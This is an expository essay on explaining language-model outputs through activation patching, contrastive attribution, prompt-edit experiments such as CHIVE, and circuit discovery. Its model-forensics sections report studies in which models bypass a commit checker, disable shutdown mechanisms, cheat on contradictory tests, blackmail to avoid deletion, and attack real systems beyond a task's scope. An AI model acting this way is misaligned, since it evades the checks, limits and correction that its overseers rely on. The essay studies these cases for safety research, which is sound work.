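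An experiment that swaps only A therefore can't refute the claim that A is part of the explanation. But the explanation leaves out B, which is inactive in both runs for different reasons. In the true run B has no landmark to respond to, and in the false run A is already active. The definition omits B because it compares values, not the reasons for them, even though B would prevent anyone from fixing the model by disabling A.

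Real backups usually compensate only partly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites an experiment in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so researchers can still detect the original component's effect when they swap it alone.

In a large network, the theorem is true but not very useful, because it doesn't predict the results of the informative experiments, which swap only some of the differences.

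### Patching is already a comparison

Activation patching makes both of Miller's comparisons. The logit difference between "Sydney" and "Canberra" sets the foil, and the shorter prompt is the surrogate. A patching result therefore answers a contrastive question, whether or not the researcher thought of it that way.

Suppose the shift of 1.8 towards "Sydney" comes from two heads that act directly on the logits. A landmark head adds 1.0 to the logit of the city where the landmark stands. A famous-city head adds 0.8 to the logits of both Sydney and Melbourne at any mention of a landmark. The table shows how much Sydney's lead over the foil falls when we replace each head's output in the false run with its output from a comparison prompt.

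| Comparison prompt | Foil | Landmark head | Famous-city head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The capital of Australia is | Melbourne | 1.0 | 0 |
| The capital of Australia, home of the Great Barrier Reef, is | Canberra | 1.0 | 0 |
| The largest city of Australia, home of the Opera House, is | Canberra | 0 | 0 |

If the foil is Melbourne, the famous-city head has no effect, because it helps both cities equally. If the comparison prompt mentions the Great Barrier Reef, the head again has no effect, because it responds to any landmark and so gives the same output in both runs. The last comparison prompt keeps the Opera House, so neither head's output changes, and patching would instead find components that distinguish "capital" from "largest city".

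All these results are correct, and together they are much more informative than any one alone. From the first row alone, we couldn't tell whether a head was bringing in the landmark's location or favouring famous cities. The next two rows separate these explanations.

Heimersheim and Nanda give similar examples with real prompts. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can take activations from "The Louvre is in" to find the components that deal with the landmark, or from an Italian version of the sentence to find where the model represents the language. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any component that responds to political leaders in general. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that in activation patching the comparison prompt "essentially defines the task".

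The choice of comparison can have a large effect on published findings. Earlier research on factual recall added random noise to the prompt's token vectors and found that MLP layers around layer 16 mattered most. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) repeated the experiment with a real replacement word instead of noise, and the clear peak at layer 16 disappeared.

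Comparing with a foil can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a swap that only damages the model tends to make all answers closer to equally likely. In the false run, such damage would reduce Sydney's lead over Canberra even if the component had nothing to do with either city. They recommend checking the two answers separately as well as the difference between them.

### Contrastive attribution

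Researchers can use the same comparison to find which words in a prompt mattered. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced this approach for language models. In its main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods usually rate the last word, "from", as the most important. That explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why the word is "barking".

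With "crying" as the foil, the most important word is "dog", because dogs bark more than they cry. With "walking" as the foil, it is "stop", because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking. One of their methods erases each word i in turn and calculates

score(i) = [q(t | x) − q(t | x without i)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x without i)],

where t is the model's answer, f is the foil, x is the prompt and q is the model's score for a token. If q is the logit and we treat the Opera House phrase as a single word, its score is 0.4 − (−1.4) = 1.8, the same shift as before.

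Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical version with "herself". Here, "teenagers" determines which pronoun is correct. Contrastive methods usually ranked such words higher than standard methods did, and the standard methods sometimes did no better than random scores. This is good evidence that contrastive explanations match what a linguist would expect, but weaker evidence that they describe the model's computation, since a model could get the grammar right in some other way.

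The formula barely takes the foil into account when q is a probability and the foil is very unlikely. Suppose that erasing a word lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises the foil's from 0.001 to 0.002. The contrastive score is 0.401, almost the same as the 0.4 we would get without a foil. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the answer's share of the two probabilities, p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)). This share falls only from 99.9% to 99.6%, which correctly shows that the word had little to do with the choice between the two. For single tokens, the share depends only on the logit difference, so patching experiments that use the logit difference avoid the problem.

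Conti and colleagues studied systems that translate English speech into languages with grammatical gender, where "I was curious" needs a masculine or a feminine adjective. Explanations from the older formula correlated at 0.93 with explanations that used no foil, while those from the new formula correlated at 0.33. When they removed the 5% of the audio that the new method ranked highest, the system switched to the masculine for more than 70% of the feminine words it still translated with one of the two forms. The rate of switching from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%. They suggest that the masculine may be the system's default, in which case the audio may contain nothing that triggers it. A false answer from a language model could also be a default, and then no word in the prompt would explain it.

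*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant successor for someone investigating a false answer. It applies the method to failures on standard benchmarks. For each failure, Tan, Zhang and colleagues find the first token at which the response goes wrong and choose a better token as the foil. They trace the difference between the two tokens' logits back to the words of the prompt, using backward rules like those used in relevance patching.

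In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, without commas. The small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. When the comma was compared with "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction barely favored "and" over the comma. In the larger Qwen3-4B, it clearly favored "and". The word's weak influence in the small model is a plausible explanation of the error, and a more specific one than that the model is bad at following instructions.

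Tan and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted words affected the model's choice. In all 60 failures, masking an average of 1.7 of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to replace the wrong token as the model's top choice, though the new choice wasn't necessarily right.

Interpreting the highlighted words takes judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on the type of failure in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing their categories, they agreed on 83% of the coding cases. The method also left many math errors unexplained. For example, one model approximated a power as 1.40 instead of 1.41, and Tan and colleagues think explaining the wrong digit may require tracing individual neurons.

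### Convenient comparisons

An investigator could choose whichever comparison gives the most convenient answer. If a developer compares the longer Australia prompt with the shorter one, the explanation is the user's irrelevant remark about the Opera House. If the user compares the model with a better one that answers "Canberra" to both prompts, the explanation is the model's weakness. Both explanations are true, but the first suggests that the user should change the prompt, and the second that the developer should change the model.

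The evidence is mixed on how much the choice of comparison input matters. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used multiple-choice questions to look for features behind sycophancy in the model Gemma-2-2B. The method failed completely when the comparison text came from Wikipedia or the general web, because that text lacked the multiple-choice format. But *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of making the comparison input for models of protein sequences and found that all of them recovered the same core mechanism. The choice mainly affected how many other components were recovered with it.

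Those results are about whole tasks. For single outputs, Tan and colleagues tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten most important tokens stayed the same. That is reassuring, but 12 cases are few, and all the foils were plausible alternatives, whereas a self-serving investigator would have no reason to choose a plausible one.

The best protection is to let the question determine the comparison. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, people ask why when something surprises them, so the natural foil, the case to compare against, is whatever they expected. The survey adds that listeners are good at guessing an unstated foil but can't be certain of it, so an investigator can ask. Once the comparison is fixed, the results of the swaps no longer depend on anyone's preferences. Reporting several comparisons also makes it harder to hide an inconvenient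 one.

### Defects that both runs share

A more serious objection is that a fault present in both runs disappears from the explanation. The model gives "Sydney" a probability of 20% even on the shorter prompt, which suggests that it hadn't learned Australia's capital well. The logit for "Sydney" starts 1.4 below the logit for "Canberra", and the Opera House phrase raises it by 1.8 relative to "Canberra". In a better model where "Sydney" started 5.0 below, the same phrase would leave it 3.2 below, with a probability of about 4%. The weak starting point is therefore an important cause of the error, but comparing the two prompts can't reveal it.

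Lipton would say this is how explanation should work. He imagines a car that produces thick black smoke. A complete list of the smoke's causes would include many that also make the engine run, and removing one of those could stop the car altogether. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally excludes those shared causes and points to the fault.

This is a good argument when nothing is wrong with the shared causes, as in the car. It is much weaker when the comparison case has the same defect in a milder form. If Smith and Jones both had syphilis, the disease wouldn't explain why only Smith developed paresis, but a doctor should still treat both.

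The solution is to compare against a case without the defect. Tan and colleagues did this by giving larger models the prompts that the small model had failed on. The words of the instruction clearly counted against the error in the larger models, but on average they did not in the small one. Tan and colleagues also compared versions of Olmo-3-7B from different stages of training. Comparisons between models of different sizes are harder to follow up with patching, because the models don't have matching components to swap. Both kinds of comparison require someone to suspect a shared defect first.

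### Long answers without a single foil

The Australia example is unusually convenient because the error and the right answer are each a single word. Most chatbot responses are much longer and could be written in many acceptable ways. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that two common software toolkits typically explain only a single next-token prediction.

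Tan and colleagues reduce a long response to its first wrong token, and require that replacing this token with the foil lead to a correct answer. They obtained a usable pair for 41% of math failures, but for about 20% of failures in coding and instruction following and 17% in tasks where the model acted as an agent. The main obstacle was finding a suitable foil, which they could not do for 37% to 68% of failures, depending on the benchmark. This may be because many errors build up over several steps, so no single replacement repairs them. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps, but leave this to future work.

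Another option is to drop the foil and keep the second prompt. *DeltaTrace* (2026) takes a stored response and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens:

F(x; y) = Σ log p(y(t) | x, y(<t)),

where x is the prompt, y(t) is the token at position t and y(<t) is the part of the response before it. It calculates this total for the original prompt and again with some of the prompt's tokens masked, and divides the difference among those tokens.

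Suppose the stored response is "Sydney is the capital", and masking the Opera House phrase lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.6 to 0.2. The other words are about equally likely in both runs, because each run scores them with "Sydney" already in place. The log probability of the response therefore falls by about ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.1. This drop would be the same whether the lost probability went to "Canberra", to "Melbourne" or to a refusal. An investigator would learn that the phrase made this response more likely, but not what the model would have written without it.

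## The view that experiments on the prompt explain more than internal readings

The easiest comparison is with a run of the same model on an edited prompt, called a counterfactual prompt. Anyone who can query the model can do this, without having to decide what an internal feature means. In the Australia example, someone could replace the Opera House with the Great Barrier Reef, or ask for the seat of government instead of the capital, and count how often the model still answers "Sydney".

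Some researchers think experiments on the prompt are the best way to find out why a model did something, even when they could also examine its activations. Their evidence comes partly from several investigations of alarming behaviour, in which small edits to the prompt pointed to an innocent cause. It also comes from a large test in 2026, in which tools that read activations did not help anyone predict what an edit would do.

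### Model forensics

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model took a harmful action. It counts the action as misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. It also lists ten alarming behaviours for which a closer look suggested a benign explanation, so a harmful action is weak evidence of bad intent.

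The research paper behind this view, *Model Incrimination*, uses a two-step procedure. The investigators first read the transcript, including the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. They use the chain of thought only as a source of hypotheses, because it may omit or misstate what caused the action. They then work out what each hypothesis predicts, edit the prompt or the model's working environment, and run the model many times to see which predictions hold. Nobody knows the true motive in any of the paper's six test environments, so the investigators rely on agreement between independent experiments.

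For a long transcript, investigators can also restart the model from different points. If the bad action is common when the model restarts from turn 40 but rare when it restarts from turn 20, something between those turns made it likely. Repeatedly halving the interval narrows 1,000 turns to one with about ten restarting points, although each point needs many runs.

### The blocked commit

One of the paper's cases concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The investigators gave it a simple programming task. It had to set up a type checker, a program that finds code using the wrong kind of data, and make it run before every commit (a saved change to the project). It then had to add and commit a small marker file. But the project already contained many type errors, so the new checker blocked the model's own commit.

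The model could fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the checker. It bypassed the checker in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes arguments that the model's approach was more proper than the user's.

The investigators' main hypothesis was that the model used the workaround to avoid work. If so, it should use the workaround less often when there is less work to avoid. As they reduced the number of type errors, the rate of workarounds fell smoothly.

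They also considered whether the model had misinterpreted the task as requiring it to leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

The investigators still had to find out whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. A model that knew this might try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. A narrow review would miss the workaround, and a broad one would catch it. If the model was hiding something, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing the errors honestly, but it never did.

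*If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. The first claim is better supported than the second. Laziness would produce a smooth fall in the rate, although a model that doubted whether it could fix so many errors might also show one. The second claim rests on a test that may have found nothing for other reasons. The model may have suspected an evaluation, found the choice of review confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. The investigators say that they could easily be wrong about this.

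The investigators define a motivation as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain behaviour across many contexts. "Laziness" may sound too human for a language model, but in this sense it means that one short description predicts what the model does when the amount of work changes, whatever is happening inside it.

### When clearer instructions remove the behaviour

In another investigation, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, models were solving math problems when they learned that they were about to be shut down. Some disabled the shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The investigators found that the models were confused about whether those instructions took priority over the instruction to complete the problems. When the prompt was changed to give priority to allowing shutdown, the behaviour disappeared.

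A model with a strong goal of keeping itself running would have had the same reason to resist after the clarification as before it. The models may have had some tendency to keep themselves running, but if so, one clear instruction was enough to override it.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a similar result. AI agents had to write code to a specification that one of the tests contradicted, and they were told the work would be accepted when all the tests passed. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88% of their runs overall. When one added sentence stated which requirement took priority, none of the models cheated in 280 runs. In 279 of those runs, the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict.

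The ambiguity was therefore a but-for cause of the cheating, though not the only cause, because two Claude models received the same ambiguous instructions and followed the specification anyway. Whether the prompt or the model is to blame again depends on the comparison. A developer could fix the problem by changing either one.

An edit to the prompt can also reduce a behaviour without eliminating it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and blackmailed someone in 86% of runs. The prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without this instruction, the rate fell to 18%, so the instruction explains most of the blackmail, but something else must explain the rest.

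### Searching for the smallest edit

In these cases a person thought of the edit, but software can also search for one by trying changes to the prompt until it finds a small edit that changes the answer. Researchers call the result a contrastive prompt or a prompt-counterfactual explanation.

The longer Australia prompt has twelve tokens, so there are 4,095 ways to delete one or more of them. A simpler search deletes each token in turn, keeps the deletion that lowers the probability of "Sydney" most, and repeats. This takes at most 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 runs. For a short answer, the software can read the probabilities directly from each run. For a long answer, it has to sample several responses after each edit and use a classifier to check whether they still contain the error, which takes much more computation.

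The smallest edit is not always a good explanation. Deleting "Australia" would probably change the answer, but only because it changes the question, so the search must be limited to edits that keep the true answer the same. There may also be several equally small edits, such as replacing "Opera" or deleting "House", and finding one doesn't rule out the others. The search finds an edit that is enough to remove the error, but someone still has to work out why that edit removes it.

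### CHIVE

In August 2026, researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme published a system that does both parts of this work. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE uses AI agents to find and investigate strange behaviour in a model's ordinary responses, in four steps.

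1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
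3. An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, samples new responses, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. A separate model answers the yes-or-no question for each response.
4. An independent judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the explanation. For the test data, Karvonen and colleagues averaged five scores and kept investigations that reached at least 8 out of 10.

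Each investigation costs about one or two dollars. In the main example, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a piece of animation code. The code included a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

The table shows how often Gemma made this error after various edits.

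| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with the names "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Both names replaced, by "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" replaced, by "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" replaced, by "offset" | 7% |
| Both names replaced, by "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The function alone, without the surrounding code | 93% |
| A comment added to explain what the two inputs do | 73% |

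The explanation is that Gemma relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. The results together support this better than any single edit does. Replacing either name removes most of the errors, so the high error rate depended on both. Names with a similar meaning cause some of the same errors, and the surrounding code makes little difference. The comment may not have helped, because with 30 responses per version, a drop from 87% to 73% could easily be chance.

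CHIVE can also correct a model's own account. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought described the show as a big hit. Someone who read only this reasoning would have attributed the choice to the show's popularity, but the show was first on the list. When it came last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

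Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits and don't treat CHIVE's written explanations as established, since a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The measured effects can show that the names "max" and "min" caused the error, but CHIVE isn't meant to explain how the network turned those names into a wrong range.

### Do internal readings add anything?

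Karvonen and colleagues used the measured effects to test interpretability tools on natural behaviour. They gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The predictor estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the true claims, the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and in the false ones by at most 15. The false claims were hard to dismiss because the investigator agent had picked each of those edits as worth testing.

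Some predictors saw only the transcript. Others could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads the activations of the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools:

- An activation oracle answers questions about a stretch of activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at each chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into a small number of active features, which come with short labels.

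The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, with three models as the predictor.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
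| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini perform much worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result by varying the number of requests and tokens, having another model spend a night improving the instructions for each tool, and repeating the test on Qwen3-8B with and without a chain of thought, but the tools still didn't help.

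The tools did influence the predictors. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on more than a tenth of the claims, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on the true ones.

In one of the successes, from an earlier run, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The tool's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can and can't generate text. The predictor lowered its estimate that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25. This was a change in the right direction, because adding the requirement to the prompt had no effect on the recommendation.

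In one of the failures, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default value for a different tool. Changing the default stopped this, so Gemma must have been copying it. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. The predictor therefore lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

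Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail because they describe the prompt feature and the behaviour but not the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of the 479 true claims they examined. Vaguer clues to the link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the transcript already showed.

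This diagnosis also explains why the same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests. In those tests, researchers trained a secret into a model, such as a word it must not reveal, and an investigator had to find it. The secret wasn't in the prompt, so a concept that appeared in the activations but not in the text was a strong clue. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually a detail in the prompt, and the investigator has to work out which of the many visible details mattered.

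The tools may still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but in two published cases the right explanation was not hard to guess without them. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed a cause, including the triangle problem with the memorised 48 and the tool result that Claude misreported. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For the triangle problem and the misreported tool result, each model had the published cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts.

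### How far the result reaches

The test defines the right answer as the result of a prompt experiment, so an investigator who ran the experiment would score almost perfectly. It therefore does not directly compare prompt experiments with internal readings. In the test, three tools for reading activations did not improve predictions of such results over those made from the transcript alone.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and every other method that changes activations from their test, because using one would come close to running the experiment itself. They also did not test attribution graphs, which include the connections between features. They suggest that activations alone may be inherently incomplete evidence of causes, and that recovering the causal link may require access to the weights or circuits. If so, the methods that Lindsey and colleagues used on the Karpathy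 question could still succeed where the tested tools failed.

The choice of behaviours also favoured the transcript over internal readings. CHIVE keeps behaviours that occur often and that an edit to the prompt can change. Most are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. In the blog version of the paper, Karvonen and colleagues say that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations, but add that failing on simple, checkable causes is not an encouraging sign for harder ones.

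A more important difference is that developers mostly use these tools on questions that no rerun can settle. For example, rerunning a model can't show whether it secretly suspected that it was being tested, because no edit to the prompt removes only the suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable for such questions, because nothing else provides evidence about these internal states.

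But they point out that claims about what a model believed often imply a claim about what it would have done. For example, a report that a model saw its bypass of a permission as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the permission. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader of the transcript would have concluded without the tools. This is a fair criticism of the episodes in Anthropic's system cards, and the omission would be easy to correct.

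### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Another possibility is to ask the model itself how an edit would change its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to make these predictions. Each training example showed the model one of its own transcripts and a claim about an edit, and the model had to answer yes or no. They used about 37,000 examples for the smaller model and 40,000 for the larger one.

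On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUROC. They also improved on a task they hadn't trained for. In one version, a user describes a quarrel, adds an opinion about who was at fault, and asks for a verdict. The model then has to say whether its verdict would have been different without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. After training, it said yes for 82% of the verdicts that did depend on the opinion and 9% of those that didn't. The larger model still said yes far too rarely, doing so for only 11% of the verdicts that depended on the opinion.

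Karvonen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on the data about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training therefore seems to teach models general patterns in how a model responds to edits, rather than how to look inside themselves.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, but this worked less well. They gave these explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The weaker predictors improved, but the stronger ones got worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

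### Edits that change several things

A prompt experiment identifies a cause only if the edit changes that cause and nothing else, which is hard to do in ordinary language. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a second case involving Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to write a prompt that would make another model better at math. It often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. When the investigators made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that the original behaviour was poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. But the note might also have suggested to the model that someone was watching, which could have made a deliberate cheat stop too.

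Causes can also hide one another. Aditya and Gerson asked a later model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email seeking investment for a company. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client was using the company's product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model exposed this in 65% of runs, for example by adding a warning to the email. The rate fell to 0% when the review contained nothing troubling.

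To find out which aspects of the surveillance mattered, they removed one possible motive at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, and removing legal risk and removing harm to investors each lowered it by roughly ten points. The rate fell close to zero, to about 3%, only when they removed several motives together. Moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% when other motives were already gone. That drop is small, but Aditya and Gerson reasonably warn that testing factors one at a time can miss some of them. Backup heads create the same problem, which is no easier to solve in a prompt.

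The position of an edit can matter as well as its content. Anthropic investigated incidents from its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. In one experiment, a reminder about which systems the task covered stopped Claude Mythos 5 far more often when it came last in the prompt than when it came three turns earlier. An investigator who tried only the earlier position could have concluded that the limits of the task had no influence on the model's behavior.

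Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than resampling or interpretability tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. Aditya and Gerson, by contrast, think carefully edited prompts are by far the best way to verify a hypothesis. Anthropic's own investigation gives their view some support. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real systems because they believed, as they said in their reasoning, that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that claim, partly because stronger evidence that the systems were real changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did. Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan only in response to an unambiguous statement.

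Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a similar gap in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model had targeted a real person while describing that person as simulated. When the model resumes a long task, it reads a summary of earlier work. The investigators added facts to this summary showing that the person was real, then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the target. As they added facts, the model more often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking. Its stated belief therefore explained its behaviour poorly, and the investigators could show this by editing the prompt, without access to activations.

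### Motives and frequencies

Even a clean edit can leave several possible motives, because many motives can produce the same behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a way to practise telling them apart. In one test task, a model has to repay a friend and secretly send money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. The researchers also had a model repay the friend honestly, then changed the spelling of the address throughout its transcript. The payment looks the same in both cases, but a good forensic method should show that only the first model meant to send it to the wrong person.

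Motive matters less for the Australia pair, since nobody suspects the model of wanting to mislead people about capitals. A more relevant limit is that prompt experiments usually measure how often something happens. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, got around the type checker in 13% of runs. Reducing the number of errors shows what makes a workaround more likely, but since those runs all used the same prompt, the prompt can't explain why one included a workaround and the next did not.

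As with the made-up capitals, this matters little when an effect is close to all-or-nothing, as in the randomNum example. The Opera House phrase has a weaker effect, so it is unclear whether the user who saw "Sydney" would have seen "Canberra" without it. Rerunning the edited prompt with the same random draw might answer this for that occasion, whereas taking more samples would only make the estimates of the two probabilities more precise.

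## Whether a circuit explains one answer or a class of prompts

Interpretability researchers often find a circuit for a task, such as naming capitals, by scoring every connection in the network on hundreds of prompts, averaging the scores, and keeping the connections with the highest averages. Someone who asks why a model answered "Sydney" wants to know about one run, and it isn't obvious that a circuit can explain a single run.

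### The case for explaining only classes

Scores from a single prompt are noisy. Suppose a connection adds 0.1 to the logit difference on every prompt, and an attribution method estimates this effect with a random error of about 0.5. On one prompt, nobody could distinguish this connection from one with no effect. If the errors are independent, averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the error to 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016, which is small enough to detect the effect.

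An explanation should also predict how the model will behave on new prompts. If the model answered "Sydney" because a head favours famous cities whenever the prompt mentions a landmark, then mentioning the Hagia Sophia in a prompt about Turkey should make "Istanbul" more likely. This explanation is a claim about a class of prompts. An account that applies only to the Australia prompt makes no such prediction, so testing other prompts can't disprove it.

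Such an account is also too easy to produce. Even the small model Llama-3.2-1B has 386,713 connections between its components. A single output gives a circuit only one logit difference to match, so many different circuits could match it by accident. A circuit for a task has to match the model on hundreds of prompts, including some that the researchers held back when choosing the connections.

There is some direct evidence that different prompts share mechanisms. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that give instructions for it. One attention head in Llama 3.1 produced output related to "cities" on both kinds of prompt when the task was to name a country's capital, and output related to "companies" when the task was to match products with their producers. If a head does the same job however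 someone phrases the request, it makes sense to describe that job once for all the prompts.

### Averages that describe no run

An average over prompts may not describe the model's run on any one of them. Suppose half of the prompts about capitals depend on head A and the other half on head B. Averaging gives each head half the effect it has on the prompts that depend on it, and both heads enter the circuit. This circuit reproduces the model's answer on every prompt, although no single run uses both heads.

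Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether this happens by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, in one dataset. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the connections in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every connection replaced.

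| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task's prompts, so the model probably performs the two tasks differently. Yet the mixed dataset produced a single circuit that does well on both, and almost all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the last row would have no reason to suspect that the circuit combined two mechanisms. High faithfulness across a class of prompts is therefore weak evidence that one mechanism handles them all.

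The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four standard tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on the other's variant. In 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. The 7 failures are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, because when only one circuit works on both variants, it may simply contain the other. Scores can still drop sharply in these one-way pairs. In one model, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that job and 0.27 on retrieving the eighth.

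A bigger problem for someone investigating an error is that averaging over prompts removes noise but can also hide the cause of the error. Researchers normally choose tasks that the model performs well, so false answers are rare in their datasets. Suppose 5 of 600 prompts go wrong because a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference in favour of the false answer, and the head does nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 2.0 × 5/600, or about 0.017, so researchers will almost certainly leave it out of the circuit.

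### Circuits for a single query

Wu and Barez look for "query circuits", each of which explains the answer to one prompt. Their first result, however, supports using a circuit for a class of prompts. On the gift task (indirect object identification) in GPT-2 Small, they limited each circuit to 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Circuits built with EAP-IG from single prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while a circuit for the whole task recovered about 65%.

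These figures aren't perfectly comparable. The first is an average over individual prompts, while the second describes the dataset as a whole, where overshooting on one prompt can offset undershooting on another. But Wu and Barez accept that the single-prompt circuits are worse. They blame noise in the gradients and scoring each connection separately, which misses joint effects. Averaging over a dataset dilutes a score that is high on only a few prompts.

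The argument from noise is right about the usual method, but a single run may still have a compact circuit that the method fails to find.

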